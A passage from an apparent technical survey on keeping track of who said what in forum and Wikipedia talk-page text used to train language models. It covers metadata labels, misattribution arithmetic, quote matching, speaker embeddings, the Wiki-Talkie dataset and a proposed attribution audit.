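The label also has to be specific. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that training with full web addresses let a model reach, with 60 billion tokens, the performance that normally takes 100 billion, while broad topics and quality scores gave no speed-up. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that finer versions of the same labels did help. A quality score with three levels made no difference, but one with at least ten times as many levels saved about as much data as web addresses.

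A website's name is the same for every post on a forum, so a model can use it to recognize a forum about bridges, but not to work out whether Ana or Ben is speaking. Usernames distinguish between speakers, so they ought to help more, but none of these studies tried them, and all of the studies measured general knowledge or reasoning, not attribution.

*MAPLE* (2026) comes closer to a question where the right answer depends on the source. It used news text labelled by place and found that keeping the labels during pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of adding them to the question later. According to the paper, its test would suit any label that decides between competing valid answers, such as the date for "Who is the president?" A speaker's name is also such a label for "Is the old bridge safe?" One could ask a model to continue a post under Ana's name and then under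 Ben's, and see whether the answer changes.

Large models already train with similar labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on texts that were each preceded by labels for content type, language, subject area and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict the labels as well as the text. After that, it received them only as input. The labels listed in the paper do not include the author of a post.

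Labeling the source of a text also makes a wrong label more harmful. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses the sum from the bridge example, with Wikipedia and Reddit in place of Ana and Ben. Without a label, a few Reddit-like sentences can shift the model's guess about the source. A label removes that guess from the sum and leaves only the prediction for the stated source, even if the label is wrong.

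If Ana's post, which continues with "safe", carries Ben's name, a model that trusts labels completely gives "safe" a probability of 0.1, the figure for Ben. The training penalty is −log 0.1, or about 2.3, compared with about 0.8 when the post has no name and the probability is 0.45. The correction changes what the model predicts for Ben. A wrong label therefore has a larger effect on a model that relies more on labels.

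### How far wrong names shift a speaker's record

A little arithmetic shows how much misattribution could distort what a model learns about one person. Suppose that 90% of the passages Ben writes about the bridge call it unsafe. A scraper has removed the quote marks from his posts, so that 10% of the passages under his name are really quotations from opponents. The opponents have the reverse pattern and call the bridge unsafe only 10% of the time. The share of passages under Ben's name that call it unsafe is then

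0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The first product is Ben's own passages and the second is his opponents'. His record drops from 90% to 82%, which blurs his view without reversing it. In general, if a person holds a view in a share a of their own passages, the people they quote hold it in a share b, and a share q of the passages is quoted, the record shows

(1 − q) × a + q × b

It is harsh to assume that Ben quotes only opponents with exactly the reverse pattern. In the 4forums data, about 74% of the replies that took a clear side disagreed with the quotation. If Ben quotes opponents 74% of the time and allies the rest, b is 0.74 × 0.1 + 0.26 × 0.9, or about 0.31, and his record shows 84%.

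When 10% of passages are attributed to the wrong speaker, most of the passages under a frequent poster's name are usually still correct, but someone who appears only once has no other passages to offset an error. The table gives the chance that most of the passages under Ben's name express the opposite of his usual view, assuming his opponents express the two views in the reverse proportions.

| Passages under Ben's name | All correctly attributed | 10% from opponents |
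|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Even with correct names, a single passage misrepresents Ben's usual view 10% of the time, because he sometimes departs from it. Misattribution raises this to 18%. With eleven passages, the chance of misrepresenting his usual view is below 1%, with or without misattribution.

These figures assume that each passage is misattributed independently, that a model learns a person's views roughly by counting, and that it never detects from the content that a passage is out of character. The last assumption probably overstates the damage for frequent posters, since a model trained on many of Ben's posts could detect that a sentence isn't his. For someone who appears only once in the training data, the model has nothing to compare the sentence with. If intact quote marks had as little influence on training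 as the warnings in *Negation Neglect*, the same arithmetic would apply even to undamaged posts.

The least realistic assumption is that attribution errors are independent. They come in clusters, because one decision about page layout can affect every thread on a forum. They also depend on how people post. Suppose Ben thinks the bridge is unsafe, and answers everyone who calls it safe by quoting one of their sentences before writing one of his own. If the scraper loses all his quote marks, only 50% of the sentences under his name will call the bridge unsafe, however often he posts. If he quotes three sentences for every two he writes, that share falls to 40%, and he appears, on balance, to trust the bridge.

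## Methods for recovering and marking speakers in training text

Several programs process a forum post before it reaches a training set, and each can preserve or lose the record of who said what. Repairs made early in this process mostly copy that record. Later repairs have to infer the speaker, so they take more work and introduce new errors.

### Taking names and reply links from the site

Some sites offer their records through an API, so dataset builders can skip text extraction. Meital and colleagues used ConvoKit in this way to collect the text, time, author and parent of each Reddit comment, then joined the comments into trees.

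Other forums need a template, a short set of rules for finding the username, the post and any quotation in the page's HTML. One template can serve every thread with the same layout, so each additional thread takes almost no work, but an error in the template affects all of those threads. For example, if the forum changes its design, the rule for usernames may match nothing or the wrong text in every thread.

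Storing the parent post's identifier along with the speaker's name takes only a few bytes, whereas a lost reply link is hard to infer later. Meital and colleagues gave their best model the correct tree so far, including authors and times, but its F1 at predicting new branches was only about 0.7 in all three forums. On ChangeMyView, a third of the new branches it predicted were false alarms. When the researchers trained it on one forum and tested it on another, F1 fell by 9.7% on average.

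If Ben deletes his post and the builder drops it, Cy's sentence about the council has no parent, and a poorly written program might attach it to Ana's post. Leaving an empty post in Ben's place in the tree prevents this.

If the links are gone for good, a training method can at least avoid committing to a wrong one. *EM Pre-training for Multi-party Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) treats the post that a reply answers as a hidden variable. In the notation used earlier for speakers, the idea is roughly this:

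p(reply | thread) = Σ over earlier posts j of p(j | thread) × p(reply | thread, answering j)

Training alternates between estimating which post each reply answers and adjusting the model to fit the estimates. Dee's "I think you are right" would count partly as an answer to Ana and partly as an answer to Ben. That is better than attributing it wholly to Ben, but her five words provide little evidence for favoring Ana.

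### Removing, keeping or marking quotations

Removing quotations takes little work, and StarCoder's builders removed the copies of earlier messages that email programs add to replies. If the program finds every quotation, all the remaining words belong to the post's author. But removal can obscure what a reply means. Ben quoted Ana's first sentence, not the one about her van. Without the quotation, a reader can still work out what his "It is not" denies if his post comes right after hers, but not if the dataset stores each post separately. More than half the posts on 4forums contain a quotation, so removal would make many replies there harder to understand.

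Keeping the greater-than signs preserves the meaning, but the signs identify speakers only if every level still has its attribution line.

A builder can also mark quotations more explicitly, as Dutta and colleagues did with special tokens. They finetuned Longformer, a model that can read 4,096 tokens at once, on about 120,000 paths through ChangeMyView threads, hiding words such as "because" and "however" for the model to fill in. They then trained and tested it on 113 threads in which annotators had marked claims and the reasons for them.

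The finetuned model had an F1 of 0.59 at finding claims and reasons, compared with 0.56 without the hidden-word training. It scored 0.67 at deciding how two of them were related, compared with 0.62 without that training. These gains are not evidence that the quote tokens help, because no comparison removes only the tokens. The paper also compares Longformer with a model that read one comment at a time, but that comparison changes the context as well as the format.

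Longformer normally lets a token attend only to its neighbours, but selected tokens can attend to the whole thread. Dutta and colleagues gave this wider reach to the user tokens, which label the speakers, and found that the model judged the relation between two statements better without it. They don't explain why. The prompt for that task already named the user behind each statement, so perhaps the model gained little from the labels elsewhere in the thread.

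Putting a name in the opening marker, as the Flashback format does, would also identify the speaker but add a few tokens per quotation. It may improve how a model reads a thread more than what the model learns, since the warnings in *Negation Neglect* had little effect.

### Matching quoted words to earlier posts

When a quotation has no name, a program can search for the original:

1. Sort the posts by time, and separate each post's new text from its quotations.
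2. Compare each quotation with the new text of every earlier post, and find the longest run of shared words.
3. If the run is long enough, give the quotation the name of that post's author.
4. If it is not, record the speaker as unknown.

The search has to exclude quoted text. Ben's post quotes Ana's sentence "The old bridge is safe", so a program that took the nearest copy would attribute the sentence to Ben.

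Searching for quotations within one thread takes little computation. The 4forums collection that Walker and colleagues introduced has 390,704 posts in 11,800 discussions, or about 33 per discussion. A discussion with 33 posts has only 528 pairs to compare. The whole collection has about 76 billion, so a program that looks for quotations from other threads needs an index or a time limit.

Abbott, Walker and colleagues traced at least 82% of the quotations they checked on the same forum, which is the best evidence on how often matching works. The rest shouldn't be attributed by default to the people who posted them, since many could be from news articles or deleted posts.

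People also edit what they quote, so an exact match is too strict. A looser rule could accept a quotation if most of its words appear in the original in the same order, but this can misrepresent the speaker. If Ana wrote "The old bridge is safe" and someone quotes her as writing "The old bridge is not safe," five of the six quoted words match hers in order, and the program would credit her with the opposite of her view. It is safer to store the differences alongside the match, as the second version of the Internet Argument Corpus does.

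Matching can find quotations even after the quote marks have been lost, because a long run of words rarely occurs twice by chance. Short runs repeat by chance more often, so matching needs a minimum length. Without one, if a fifth person agreed with Cy by writing "I think you are right", a program would treat the sentence as a quotation from Dee.

### Speaker labels and speaker embeddings

Once a program knows who wrote each passage, it has to pass this on to the model. A label in the text works with any language model, at the cost of a few tokens per post. The alternative is a speaker embedding, a learned vector (a list of numbers) that the model adds to each token:

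input = token vector + position vector + speaker vector

In *Speaker-Aware BERT for Multi-Turn Response Selection in Retrieval-Based Chatbots*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2020) tested speaker marking with BERT, an early language model from Google. They used two speaker vectors and switched between them whenever the speaker changed. BERT had to pick the real next message in an Ubuntu help chat from ten candidates.

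The vectors raised BERT's accuracy from 78.1% to 78.6%, and from 82.5% to 83.0% after extra training on chats from the same collection. Each gain is roughly 95 more correct answers on a test of about 18,900 questions. The extra training alone raised accuracy by 4.4 points. The vectors may have added little because BERT can often infer who is speaking in a conversation between two people.

Speaker information helped far more when Gu and colleagues used it to choose what the model read. In a channel with several conversations at once, they kept only the messages that the next speaker had written or received. This time the model chose from 100 candidates.

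| Model | Ordinary context | Context selected by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| IMN (an older neural network) | 32.2% | 37.5% |
| BERT | 25.8% | 44.0% |
| BERT with speaker vectors and extra training | 26.5% | 47.7% |

Some of this gain is unrelated to speakers, because selection made the relevant messages fit within BERT's 512-token limit. In forum threads, the method can also discard useful context. If Ana posted again in the bridge thread, it would keep her earlier post and the replies from Ben and Dee but drop Cy's news about the cables. It would keep no earlier messages for Cy's first post, because nobody had written to him yet.

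Bao, He and colleagues (2021) report in *PLATO-XL* that models trained on social media conversations tend to mix up information from different people. An earlier model in the series assumed two speakers who took turns, so a third speaker would look like one of the first two. PLATO-XL, a chatbot with 11 billion parameters, gives one embedding vector to everything written by the person whose reply it is learning to predict, and a different vector to each of the other speakers. If Ana opened a thread, Ben and Cy replied, and Ana then answered Cy, both of Ana's posts would carry the same vector, while Ben's and Cy's posts would carry two others.

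The English version trained on 811 million examples from Reddit. Bao and colleagues had each chatbot talk to itself, then asked people whether its replies contradicted the conversation or themselves.

| Model | Parameters | Inconsistent replies |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 345 million | 50.8% |
| Blender | 2.7 billion | 8.4% |
| PLATO-2 | 1.6 billion | 6.8% |
| PLATO-XL | 11 billion | 2.4% |

Bao and colleagues credit PLATO-XL's lower rate of inconsistent replies to both its size and its training on several speakers. Their table includes no model of the same size without the speaker vectors, so it can't separate the two effects. The sample was also small. If each of the 50 conversations supplied five judged replies, PLATO-XL made 6 inconsistent replies and PLATO-2 made 17. The test had each chatbot talk to itself, which involves only two speakers, so it left out the larger conversations that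 the new vectors were meant for. A much smaller Chinese version of PLATO-2 had already reached an inconsistency rate of 1.6%.

Both papers describe giving a whole message one speaker's vector, so Ana's sentence inside Ben's post would get Ben's vector. The arithmetic also allows different vectors within a message. After matching, a program could give the quoted tokens Ana's vector and the rest Ben's, which would mark the quotation without adding any text. However, the dataset would then have to store a speaker for every token, and a model without speaker vectors can't use these labels.

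### Repairing Wikipedia talk pages with a language model

Templates and matching work poorly on pages that people format by hand. In *Wiki-Talkie*, Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to repair the resulting errors. Their dataset covers talk pages in German, English, Spanish, French and Italian, taken from October 2025 copies of Wikipedia.

A conventional program did the first pass. It used headings to find each topic, signatures with times to find the authors, and colons to recognise replies, then listed the comments in order of time. Mostly it assigned text by the nearest detected signature, which goes wrong when someone adds a postscript:

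```
The old bridge is safe. (Ana, 09:00)
PS: I drive a van over it every week.
It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables. (Ben, 09:20)
```

Here the van could end up as Ben's, because his is the next signature.

The language model then received the program's version of the thread and the original page. It was allowed to make three repairs. It could separate comments that the program had merged, if the speakers and the boundary were clear. It could reassign a postscript to the person who had signed just above it. It could also delete a signature left at the end of a comment. Otherwise it had to preserve the wording. If it couldn't determine the speakers with high confidence, it had to return an empty answer, which removed the thread from the dataset.

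Discarding ambiguous threads makes sense because a guessed attribution would look the same as a known one in the finished data. If Ana forgets to sign her comment, its text runs into Ben's reply denying her claim. A model may well detect that two people are speaking, but it can't tell from the page who the first one is. One retained thread, about merging two articles on horses, ends with the word "Groovy," whose author could not be identified without a signature.

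The finished dataset has 91,021 threads and 305,073 comments:

| Language | Threads | Comments | Average people per thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 38,711 | 123,520 | 2.11 |
| English | 17,645 | 59,537 | 2.06 |
| Spanish | 5,229 | 17,019 | 2.14 |
| French | 23,983 | 86,041 | 2.26 |
| Italian | 5,453 | 18,956 | 2.18 |

Fucci and colleagues report more than 42,000 German threads in their text, which doesn't match their table. They don't report how many threads they lost to ambiguity. They also dropped any thread with a comment over 1,000 words, and kept only threads in which every participant had a usable user page and belonged to a chosen group of at most 10,000 editors per language.

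That last rule favours small threads. If 30% of editors qualified, independently of one another, 9% of two-person threads would be kept but only 0.8% of four-person threads. The remaining threads are therefore probably among the easiest to attribute. The time order also does less harm in small threads, because when only two people are talking it is usually obvious who is answering whom.

Fucci and colleagues acknowledge that some misattributed comments and wrong boundaries remain. They consider these unlikely to affect their results much, but give no error rate. They also withhold the name of the model that made the repairs, so nobody else can measure its accuracy directly.

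Cost would be a problem for a larger dataset. The surviving threads contain about 18 million words, and the model had to read two versions of each thread and usually write it out again. Dolma's Reddit data is more than 3,000 times as large. Someone building a dataset that large could use the model only on threads that fail a simple check, such as those containing a comment with two signatures or none.

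The dataset replaces each username with a code that stays the same across threads, including where editors mention each other in their comments. Consistent codes were necessary for the benchmark, in which models have to write as a particular editor.

### What the Wiki-Talkie benchmark found

Fucci and colleagues gave four leading models the beginning of a thread and asked them to write the next comment as the editor who actually wrote it. They varied what they told the models about that editor. The table shows results for the model whose comments were closest to the human ones, averaged over the five languages. The overlap score is a version of ROUGE that measures shared words in the same order, where 1 is a perfect match.

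| Information about the editor | Overlap with the real comment | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 99 |
| Profile written from the editor's user page | 0.110 | 115 |
| List of behavioural traits | 0.103 | 136 |
| Traits with the reasons for them | 0.122 | 121 |
| 5 to 20 of the editor's other comments | 0.133 | 88 |

The real comments averaged 63 words. Examples of an editor's real comments improved the match for all four models, while profiles generally made it slightly worse. Longer profiles were no better than short ones. Differences between languages were small.

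The models also made more requests and more promises to edit than the editors did as a group, and they expressed less disagreement. Their share of negative responses was 2 to 10 percentage points lower than the editors'. Even with an editor's past comments to imitate, the best-matching model rarely wrote anything very positive or very negative in English.

The benchmark doesn't quite show that correct attribution improves results. A model can't receive an editor's past comments unless somebody has attributed them correctly, but some of the gain may come from what any 20 real comments would teach it, such as how long talk-page comments are and how blunt editors can be. The benchmark had no condition that gave the model another editor's comments, which would test how much of the gain depends on having the right person's.

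Fucci and colleagues judged whether the models behaved like Wikipedia's editors as a group, partly because they didn't want to encourage imitation of real individuals. Their results therefore provide little evidence about persona consistency, since a model could reproduce the right overall share of disagreement and still have one editor disagree with themselves.

### Rewriting a thread

A language model can also rewrite a thread so that every sentence names its speaker:

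```
Ana says the old bridge is safe and that she drives a van over it every week. Ben disputes Ana's claim that the bridge is safe, and says inspectors found rust in two cables. Cy replies to Ben that the council has since replaced both cables. Dee agrees with Ana.
```

This puts the name next to each claim, which helped when Khalifa and colleagues taught a model to cite documents. Ben's sentence also no longer repeats Ana's claim without attribution.

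Rewriting can turn gaps in a thread into assertions. When the thread is sorted by date, Dee's remark is ambiguous, and a careful reader may notice the ambiguity. A rewriter given that version might produce "Dee agrees with Ben", which is false and shows no uncertainty. It could also drop "Cy replies" and state as fact that both cables are new.

Wiki-Talkie includes a small check of how accurately a model rewrites what people write about themselves. One of the researchers compared 50 generated profiles with the user pages behind them. All 50 were broadly faithful, but about five had a flaw. One changed "45 years" to "42 years", and another treated the editor's username as a separate entity. None was seriously distorted, but with a sample of 50, the true rate of serious distortion could still be as high as 6%. The same check apparently found that 7 of 400 behavioural labels didn't follow from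 the reasons given for them.

User pages are an easy case because they have one author. Ramnath and colleagues' summaries of two-party conversations are closer to threads, and about a fifth of those summaries presented someone's view as fact. A full rewrite might do better, because summaries leave things out. But small error rates add up in long threads. If a rewriter misattributed 2% of posts, a thread of 28 posts would have a 43% chance of containing at least one error.

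Repair is much easier to check than rewriting. Wiki-Talkie's instructions prohibited new wording, so a simple program could confirm that every word of the repaired thread appears in the original. The program would catch invented sentences but not wrong names. A rewritten thread has new wording throughout, so a person or another model has to check it, and the models that Ramnath and colleagues tested often failed to spot swapped speakers.

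### The bridge thread from page to training text

Suppose the bridge forum publishes no records, and that Cy deleted "Ana wrote:" from his quotation to save space. The forum displays quotations in boxes, and a crude extractor has removed them. Cy's post comes out like this:

```
Cy
Ben wrote:
The old bridge is safe.
It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
The council has replaced both cables since then.
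```

Ben now seems to call the bridge safe and then contradict himself. He also seems to have written Cy's sentence.

A template applied to the HTML recovers the four usernames and the reply links, including the one from Dee to Ana. If it can also recognise the quotation boxes, most of the work is done, but this example assumes it can't.

The program processes the posts in chronological order. In Ben's post, it traces "The old bridge is safe" to Ana. In Cy's post, it traces the same five words to Ana and the next ten to Ben. "It is not" would be too short to match alone, but it is part of a longer matching passage. All 15 words appear in the same order in Ben's post, so the program can infer that Cy was quoting Ben, who was quoting Ana. The last sentence of Cy's post matches nothing earlier, so the program attributes it to Cy.

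The builder then numbers the speakers, marks both ends of each quotation and writes out the tree branch by branch:

```
user1, opening post
The old bridge is safe. I drive a van over it every week.

user2, replying to user1
Start of quote from user1
The old bridge is safe.
End of quote from user1
It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.

user3, replying to user2
Start of quote from user2
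Start of quote from user1
The old bridge is safe.
End of quote from user1
It is not. The inspectors found rust in two cables.
End of quote from user2
The council has replaced both cables since then.

user4, replying to user1
I think you are right.
```

Identifying the speakers in this thread did not require a language model. One would have been useful if Cy had paraphrased Ben instead of quoting him, or if someone had typed a reply inside another person's post. The labels take up a large part of this short thread, but they would take up a much smaller share if the posts were 100 words long.

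### An audit that counts words

A builder who has done all this still needs to know whether it worked. The audit described here is a proposal, not an established test. Its main figure is the share of words with the correct speaker:

1. Draw a random sample of threads, and have a person mark who first wrote each passage on the original pages.
2. Align the training text with those pages, word by word.
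3. Count each word as correct, wrong, unnamed or missing. Count quoted copies each time they occur, and ignore menus and labels.
4. Divide each count by the number of words that people wrote or quoted on the pages.

The original bridge thread has 56 words, of which 36 are new text and 20 are quotation. The table gives scores for several versions of the thread. Each word is attributed to the last name above it unless a mark shows otherwise.

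| Version of the thread | Correct | Wrong | Unnamed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and quote marks kept | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Quotations removed | 64% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Posters' names kept, quote marks and attribution lines deleted | 64% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| All names kept, only quote marks deleted | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Quote marks kept, all names deleted | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

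Two versions tie at 64%, although one contains no false attributions and the other credits Ben and Cy with 20 words that aren't theirs. So a builder should publish all four figures. Scoring new text and quotations separately would also help, because if a forum has few quotations, the overall score for its data could be high even if every quotation is misattributed.

Counting words can't detect a wrong addressee. The list sorted by date scores 100%, even though it makes Dee seem to agree with Ben. Also measuring the share of replies with the correct parent would reveal the error. That share would be two out of three for this list, if a reader assumes that a post without a quotation answers the one before it.

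Marking threads by hand is feasible. Kummerfeld and colleagues' annotators needed about 11 seconds per chat message to mark which message it answered. At that speed, 400 threads of 28 posts each would take about 35 hours. Forum threads would take more time because their posts are longer and annotators would also have to mark quotations.

The choice of threads matters more than the number, because one bad template can damage a whole forum. Suppose 5% of threads contain a misattribution. A sample of 400 threads, each from a different forum, would estimate this rate to within about 2 percentage points. If the sample instead has ten threads from each of 40 forums, and the correlation between threads on the same forum is 0.5, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large. The margin of error grows to about 5 points, and an auditor could hardly tell a clean dataset from one with errors in a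 tenth of its threads.
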